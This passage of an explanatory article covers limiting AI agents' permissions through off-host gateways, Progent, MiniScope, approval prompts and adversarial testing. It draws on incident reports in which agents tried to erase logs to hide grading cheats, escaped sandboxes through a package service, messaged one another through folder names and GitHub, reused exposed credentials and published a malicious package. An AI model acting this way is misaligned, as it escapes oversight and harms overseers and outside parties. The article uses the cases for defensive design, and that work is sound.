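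The safeguards customers normally have should reduce the number of attempts. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions made attacks on infrastructure less likely, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are assessing their own products after the fact. Even after a hundredfold reduction, the enforced limits may still have to stop many attempts. If 5% of tasks would otherwise lead to an attempt, 0.05% still would, or five in every 10,000.

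### Limits that held

Companies have more reason to disclose a break-in than a blocked attempt, so the published cases can't show what share of attempts succeed. The incident reports do mention some limits that worked, at least for a time.

In the clearest example, some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their logs so that the automatic grader wouldn't detect their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. This was a real test of the limit because the agents were trying hard to change the records, which were out of their reach.

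OpenAI's block on direct connections also held at first. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the network outside that machine blocked the connection. The agent got online only by going through the package service. If the block had been a setting on the virtual machine, the agent could have changed it.

Other barriers came from the people and services that received the agents' code. The maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package removed it automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run the package, and Mythos 5 had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.

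AISI's sandbox held, as Bhushan says, but AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of it, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The agents had little reason to try because they had an open internet connection. Cases where a limit blocked an agent that kept trying to get around it are more informative, although the agent in Booz Allen's laboratory test also often found another route after a refusal.

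### What a limit needs in order to hold

The agent must have no route around the check, including indirect ones. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already requires this. OpenAI concluded in its incident report that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if agents can reach shared services, cloud systems or private links that lead outside. The package service in that incident was another confused deputy, because it used its own internet access on the agents' behalf.

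The utility's agent might have no internet connection but still be able to search a parts catalogue that fetches pages from suppliers. A firewall that allows the catalogue's traffic would let the agent's request through. The utility could have the catalogue return only pages it saved overnight, though it would then sometimes show a part that has just sold out. OpenAI went further and removed the package service from the affected environment.

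The software that enforces the limit also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it, which security engineers call a separate trust domain. One separate domain may not be enough. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI now uses two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and adds controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

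Agents that are supposed to be separate shouldn't share anything they can write to. Suppose each of *n* agents has a chance *g* of finding a gap, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ.

If *g* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,200, this comes to about 70%. An average of 1.2 agents would get through on their own, but if the agents share a channel, the first to succeed can tell the other 1,199 how. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a gap that looks hard to find can still be dangerous when many agents are looking.

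Agents can communicate through shared channels that are easy to overlook. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, agents passed messages in the names of folders. At AISI, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Any agents with open internet access can therefore exchange messages, even if their machines are completely separate.

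Secrets also have to stay out of the agents' reach. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service. The agents used it to build the message board without exploiting any flaw, and later to gain administrator access. A custodian that holds the credentials would help with this, but not with the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found exposed in a public dataset, because those belonged to other people. To prevent their misuse, either OpenAI would have had to keep the agent offline or the owners would have had to cancel the credentials.

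Detection and the human decision that follows have to be fast enough for the harm in question. On 27 June, OpenAI's alert worked, but the decision that followed it failed. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The two steps could take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's package was online. OpenAI is therefore working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

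OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so an agent that behaves differently may be harder to catch.

### Checks on the agent's machine or away from it

The need for a separate trust domain affects where to put the check on each tool call. An in-process check runs in the same program as the agent, usually in its harness. An off-host check runs on another machine that the agent has no credentials for.

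Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues for the second arrangement. His gateway works as follows:

1. The user signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a number that works only once, so nobody can alter or replay the message.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records that user as the one the agent is working for.
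3. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, along with the identifier of the latest verified message.
4. The gateway checks whether the user's role allows the tool, then checks the arguments, such as the recipient or file path, and the number of recent calls.
5. It returns a decision and adds it to a log in which tampering shows. If the call needs a password, the gateway supplies it only after approving the call.

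An email that appears to come from the utility's director therefore gives the agent no extra authority. But if a contractor's email manipulates the agent while it works for the supervisor, the gateway treats the resulting call as the supervisor's. Only the rules on arguments and call rates can stop that call.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models. The 14 models that completed every scenario refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, none of the dangerous calls went through. He acknowledges that this result is partly built into the test, because the policy denied the caller those tools. Even so, the outcome no longer depended on the choice of model.

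In two agent systems that still had their own tools for running commands, opening files and browsing, the models used those tools and never contacted the gateway. An off-host check can't stop actions that bypass it. Kodathala suggests disabling overlapping tools, keeping all passwords on the gateway, and putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

In-process checks, which run inside the agent's program, have the advantage of more context. Zhou and Zhang note that where a check runs determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. Checks outside the program can cover routes that a check on tool calls misses, but they may receive only a web request or a file name. An in-process check can follow a value from its source to the call that uses it.

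When the agent asks to pay a supplier for the first time, the gateway receives the account number but can't determine whether it came from the utility's supplier register or from hidden text in an email. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs beside the agent, tracks where the number came from. In a simulated bank, Kodathala's gateway relied on a list of known payees and blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one, which an in-process check might have allowed.

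Hidden text can change what a model writes, but it can't rewrite CaMeL's interpreter unless the agent can change files or run commands on that machine. Kodathala considers in-process checks unsafe because they run in a program that an attacker can influence through the model, which therefore goes too far for some agents. The water agent has no tools for changing files or running commands, so an in-process check may be reasonable for it. A coding agent does have them, and OpenAI's agents showed how far an agent can get from inside a sandbox.

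Kodathala hasn't compared his gateway with CaMeL or any other in-process defence on the same tasks, so nobody yet knows how much security the separate machine adds. His paper is also a single-author preprint about his own design.

The utility could use both an in-process check, to track where data came from and refuse suspicious payments, and a gateway, to restrict payments to known payees and enforce the $5,000 limit. Bhushan suggests sending more context to the outside check, including the task and the full chain of delegation. The gateway could verify a signed chain, but it would have to rely on the harness's unverified claim about where an account number came from. It could safely refuse a payment because of such a claim, but should never allow one on that basis alone.

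### Testing for what is still possible

A month without incidents may mean only that the agent never tried anything. Zhou and Zhang recommend also measuring the unauthorised effects that the controls still allow. In their earlier notation, these are

*U* = α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) \ ⟦*P*⟧,

the effects that the controls make possible, minus those that the policy permits. If *O* is the set of violations anyone has observed, then *O* ⊆ *U*. An empty *O* therefore doesn't show that *U* is empty.

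To find out what is in *U*, someone has to try the forbidden actions. A tester at the utility could take the model's place, using the agent's real credentials from the agent's own machine. The results might look like this:

| Forbidden effect | Agent's logs for the past month | When the tester tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to an outside website | Two attempts, both blocked | Blocked |
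| Reach the same website through the parts catalogue | No attempts | Succeeds |
| Email the medical-needs list to a contractor | No attempts | Blocked |
| Send the list in the notes of a parts order | No attempts | Succeeds |
| Buy two pumps under an approval for one | No attempts | Succeeds if the supplier's first reply is delayed |

The record looks perfect in the logs, but the tester has found three ways to do harm. The third appears only when something goes wrong, so Zhou and Zhang would deliberately introduce timeouts, simultaneous requests and withdrawn permissions. They would also count blocked attempts separately from completed violations. The two attempts in the first row are a reason to worry about the agent but also evidence that the firewall works, and a single total would hide both. Permitted actions that the controls wrongly refuse also need a separate count.

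Anthropic says careful checks of every internet route before its evaluations could have revealed the open connection. The utility could start with a simple test, trying to open an outside web page from the agent's machine and then through each service the agent can use.

Such tests can't find every flaw. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the package service contained weaknesses that nobody knew about. The utility should also test what happens if a layer fails. It could give the tester administrator access to the parts catalogue and see whether the medical-needs list, the purchasing system and the pumps are still out of reach. If the tester can reach any of them, only the catalogue's security was protecting them, and the utility needs another barrier behind it.

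OpenAI warns that small, seemingly unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks, so a test result soon goes out of date. It is building tools that regularly attack its research environments using its own models. A utility that did the same would have to confine the testing agent at least as tightly as the maintenance agent, because the AISI and Anthropic incidents both began with agents told to attack a test network.

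## Can the limits be tight enough and still let the agent work?

The water utility has to decide what its agent may do before anyone knows what the job will involve. An agent investigating the evening pressure drop in the east of town may get stuck if it can open only the meter readings. If the utility instead allows everything that might be useful, it barely restricts the agent.

Companies tend to give agents too much access. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, writes that enterprise agents typically have every tool their role might need, whatever the task. Tighter limits do reduce how much agents get done, and agents completed fewer tasks on average with CaMeL or Fides switched on. Some of that loss is avoidable, though, because a blocked agent can often do the job another way.

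### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent compare plans before anyone hands out permissions. In slightly simplified notation, the agent looks for a plan π such that

π ∈ Π(*g*, *q*) and *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

Here *g* is the goal, *q* is the lowest acceptable quality, and Π(*g*, *q*) is the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. *A*(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs, and *G* is the set the agent already has.

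Suppose the supervisor wants a forecast of next week's water demand, to find a good night for a pump repair. The agent may read pressure logs and each street's total water use, and may run a forecasting program on the utility's own server. It has three plans, with invented error rates:

| Plan | Extra permissions needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from pressure logs on the utility's server | None | 14% |
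| Forecast from pressure logs and street totals on the utility's server | None | 8% |
| Send household meter readings to an outside forecasting service | Read household readings and send them out | 5% |

If the supervisor can accept an error of 10%, the second and third plans are both good enough, but only the second fits the grant. A program that started from the third plan and removed every unnecessary permission would still let the agent send household readings to another company, because that plan requires sending them.

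If the supervisor insists on 6%, no plan fits the current grant. The agent can then ask for a wider grant, offer the 8% forecast, or ask why the extra accuracy matters. The extra accuracy probably doesn't matter for a repair that could happen on any quiet night.

The result depends heavily on *q*, so the supervisor should set it. If the model chose *q*, it could set the standard so high that only the most intrusive plan would qualify.

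It may also be unclear which plan is less intrusive. One might need administrator access to the meter database, while another sends street totals to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang would show the supervisor both plans and explain the trade-off. Tests of whether agents choose the less powerful tool can miss such cases. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the ToolPrivBench benchmark discards scenarios in which human reviewers find the difference in privilege ambiguous.

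### Letting permissions follow the work

The agent can't write a complete plan for the pressure problem at the start. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first, because finding a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The utility could let the agent read pressure logs and street totals for the east of town. If the agent suspects a half-closed valve, it can ask for that valve's records and the contractor's emails about it. The exploration stage shouldn't include the medical-needs list, since reading data can also cause harm.

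Coding agents have a similar problem, because the files they read may contain hostile instructions. CapScope, the design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts what access a task will need and limits the agent to it before the agent reads any project files, so text in those files can't raise the limit. But if a file shows that the repair has to include another directory, the agent will need a new grant.

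Narrowing a grant involves more than choosing which tools the agent gets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent may inherit. The utility could hide its payroll tool from the agent while its parts search still returned every supplier's bank details.

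Permissions also need to end when the agent no longer needs them. The maintenance agent may need to buy a part once during a four-hour job, and purchasing access after that adds risk with no benefit. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over the agent's lifecycle. One remedy is to let a permission expire after a set number of uses. If the purchasing sub-agent's ten-minute credential also allowed only five uses, a faulty sub-agent could place five orders instead of 600.

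### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in one system. Its policy is a set of rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A program checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

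1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The policy model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. The narrowing takes effect automatically.
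4. One of the emails contains hidden text asking for the whole inbox. If the text misleads the policy model into proposing a rule that allows this, the new rule again needs approval.

A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

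*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The policy model can therefore be wrong or manipulated without silently gaining permissions. It might still write an overly broad first policy, which the solver would have no basis for rejecting.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. The figures are from a revised version of the paper.

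| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

In the Progent paper's tests, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though some models completed slightly fewer. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from a model reading the user's request before it saw any hostile text. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks fairly well. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

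In these tests, the software approved every proposed widening. Shi and colleagues chose this to represent a careless user, which makes the low attack rates more impressive. But the tests therefore measured how well a model writes policies, without any help from the guarantee against silent widening. A determined attacker could try to manipulate that model too. Three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly, although Nasr and colleagues' attackers put far more effort into beating each defence.

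When Shi and colleagues simulated a person who reviewed the first policy and every later change that widened it, no attacks succeeded. They assumed this person would never let the agent pay just anyone and would reject any malicious address. A real supervisor might not recognise a malicious address, so the result shows only what a very careful reviewer could achieve.

Some failures on ASB would have been hard for anyone to catch, because the harmful tools had names and descriptions very similar to the useful ones. Progent also doesn't check text that isn't part of a tool call, so it wouldn't stop the water agent from recommending a bad pump setting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that people can easily make mistakes when they write such policies by hand.

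### Finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the agent's plan as given and calculates the permissions the plan needs. It uses OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already offer to outside applications.

Choosing the right bundles is harder than it sounds, because they overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one bundle can authorise 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it chooses that scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

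Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ,

on condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. By default, the cost is the number of operations a scope allows. If the water agent has to read work orders and parts, two narrow scopes that allow three and four operations cost 7. A general read-only scope with 20 operations costs 20, so MiniScope picks the two narrow ones.

Counting operations gives each one the same weight, however dangerous it is. Reading the price of a bearing would add 1 to the total, as would reading the medical-needs list. Zhu and colleagues let developers assign different weights, and the utility would have to do so.

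The MiniScope paper tested its method on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and also asked language models to choose the permissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. On average, the models' choices allowed between 1.04 and 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the type of task. Newer models may do better, but MiniScope's calculation adds only 1% to 6% to the time a task takes, so there is little reason to have a model choose the permissions instead.

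Zhu and colleagues don't report how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it, so their results don't show whether it is safer or more useful than Progent. MiniScope's permissions are also coarser than Progent's. Once a user lets MiniScope's agent send mail, the agent may write to anyone. Progent can restrict the recipient, but a person or a model has to write that rule.

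### When a person has to approve

Both systems pass the hard cases to a person. Zhu and colleagues describe how products handled this in late 2025. Claude required the user's approval for every call to a tool the user had added, while Codex required it only for riskier actions, such as network access. The ready-made connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to services such as Gmail needed approval only once, when the user set them up. Developers who built their own agents often had no approval step, and many gave the agent full access because setting permissions was complicated.

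Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use to estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt someone. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits. Someone who makes 50 requests a day would therefore get 9 to 30 confirmation prompts. A simulated security-conscious user, played by a language model, received a quarter as many prompts with MiniScope as when asked about each type of operation separately.

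Progent's figure looks much lower, at 6%, but that is the share of policy changes on AgentDojo that needed approval, and one task can involve several changes. If a task involves ten, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 46% of such tasks would interrupt someone.

The number of prompts matters because people may stop reading them. Suppose *B* bad requests occur in a year, a share *s* of them produce a prompt, and the supervisor rejects a share *c* of those. The approvals then stop

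*B* × *s* × *c*

bad requests. The table uses invented numbers, with *B* at 10:

| Approval rule | *s* | *c* | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 100% | 50% | 5 |
| Ask only about wider permissions, with an attentive supervisor | 80% | 90% | 7.2 |
| Ask only about wider permissions, with a distracted supervisor | 80% | 60% | 4.8 |

Asking the supervisor less often can make the utility safer, but only if they use the time saved to read each request more carefully. Neither Progent nor MiniScope measured *c* with real people. The utility could measure it by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that the supervisor should reject.

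Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss a lot. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and let the evaluation continue. Software that reviews actions in a person's place can miss problems too. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Code's permission system failed to flag 81.0% of problem cases in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. It also found that 36.8% of actions that changed something were made through file edits, which the system's classifier never checked. The 81.0% figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but review is most valuable in ambiguous cases.

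A good approval prompt describes the action in enough detail for the reviewer to judge it. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. A reviewer can easily accept "Allow purchasing?" without thinking, but is much more likely to notice a problem with "Order ten pumps for $38,000, for delivery to an address not on file."

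The utility can also avoid asking for the same approval twice. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related calls into one request. If the supervisor has approved buying one bearing for up to $400 from a particular supplier, the agent doesn't need new approval to check stock, reserve the bearing and pay for it. It would need to ask again if the supplier raised the price to $450.

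### Permission to delete

An agent can make some of the worst mistakes without any new approval, because it received a destructive permission along with a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connections with those their advertised features needed, and found six connections that requested more than those features needed.

| Connection | Operations allowed | Operations needed |
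|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

The ChatGPT connections to Gmail and Google Calendar offered only features for reading emails and events, but requested permission to change and delete them. Claude's connection to Google Drive had an optional permission that also allowed deletion. Zhu and colleagues don't report that either product deleted anything this way, and the companies may have changed the permissions since. But if a user had granted such a permission, the service would not have blocked a deletion.

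The utility could have the same problem. Suppose its maintenance system has a single permission, "edit work orders", that also covers deletion. The supervisor asks the agent to tidy up duplicates, and the agent deletes 400 orders that look alike, including some for unfinished repairs. The agent used its own identity for a task the supervisor gave it, and no data left the utility, but its permission to edit orders also let it delete them.

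The agent doesn't need to delete anything to do this job. It could mark orders as duplicates, and a separate program could remove them after staff have had 30 days to object. The utility should also keep backups that the agent's credentials can't reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* similarly recommends that people be able to interrupt, resume and reverse any action that changes something.

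Add-ons can also give agents more permissions than they need. One type of add-on is a skill, a reusable package of instructions and code that teaches an agent how to do a type of job. *SkillScope* (2026) identified excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or just under 10%. In its tests, restricting such skills removed 88.56% of the triggered actions that went beyond the task. The agents could still complete legitimate tasks because the restrictions removed access the work didn't need.

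### Permissions that widen with no attacker present

A narrow grant may widen over time. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests. After that, the agent held every permission it had ever needed and could use all of them on any task. The utility's agent could end up with the same broad access after a few busy months, even if the supervisor had a good reason for each approval.

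Ordinary software errors can also widen permissions. Tallam describes three problems on a business AI platform already in use, where engineers had made reasonable decisions and no attacker was involved.

- When the software couldn't link a user's session to one shared workspace, it fell back to a general login. The user could then reach resources outside the workspace.
- Another part of the system reported that a user had entered an isolated workspace even when the link had failed. The user continued without the isolation.
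- The platform checked the identity that an add-on agent presented, but not whether the agent's software came from a verified source. A modified copy could have presented valid credentials.

The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail if the link failed, and the third by building add-ons from verified software. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, and three cases from one platform aren't enough to tell how common such errors are. But they are a reason for the utility to test what happens when a permission check fails, because a system that keeps working after a failure seems reliable to its users even if it has silently dropped a limit.

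Failing safely can still cause harm, because an agent may misunderstand a refusal. If the utility blocks access to the medical-needs list and the database returns an empty result instead of an error, the agent could conclude that nobody in the street is on dialysis and approve the shut-off. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) calls for separating "the search worked and found nothing" from "the search failed". An agent that can't get evidence it needs has to stop or pass the decision to a person, and say what is missing. The row filters described earlier need the same care, because they can also make a forbidden record seem not to exist.

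### Who keeps the limits up to date

Song argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it. A model provider may retire a version, or another department may rename a field in its database. The team often finds out only when something goes wrong. Song proposes a versioned contract that states what the agent must do, what it must not do and when it has to stop. Each rule has a permanent number, so tests and logs can refer to it. A named person from the business approves the rules, and a named engineer keeps the tests up to date.

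At the utility, the maintenance manager could be responsible for the rule that the agent may not close a work order without the technician's sign-off. An engineer would test that rule whenever the model or the maintenance system changed. Song requires safety rules to hold in all *k* trials, which is stricter than an average score. When *k* is small, this test can still miss a lot of failures, because a rule that holds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five trials in a row. Song illustrates the method with worked examples and reports no controlled experiment, so it is unclear how the work the contract saves compares with the work of maintaining it.

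United Nations University says any institution that uses agents has a duty to keep a written record of the harness. The record should cover which tools the agent has, which actions need approval and what each credential gives access to. It should also explain what happens after an interruption and how the harness shortens long conversations, since shortening can drop the limits on an approval. The university also wants regulators to require stronger evidence about harnesses for riskier uses, and buyers to consider how easily they could inspect or replace one. A small utility that rents a hosted agent may be unable to write such a record unless its contract requires the supplier to provide the details.

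Owners also have to answer complaints that a limit is blocking work before staff turn to an unsupervised chatbot, where the utility has neither the limit nor the log. OpenAI advises telling staff which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and prefers temporary exceptions to permanent ones. The utility could use a record of mistaken refusals to decide which rules to loosen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging any such system by its false refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.

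### How common such limits are

Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) claims that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and permission systems. Microsoft sells products for managing both, and the paper gives no figures to support the claim.

Independent audits of agent software support the same conclusion. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined several frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but didn't check by default whether each call was authorised. The survey of live MCP servers that Dantuluri and Sundi cite found many with no authentication.

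These findings are about software rather than organisations, and a careful company can add the missing checks itself. A utility that has bought an agent can ask the supplier for a list of the agent's permissions and compare it with the tool calls in last month's log to see which permissions the agent used.
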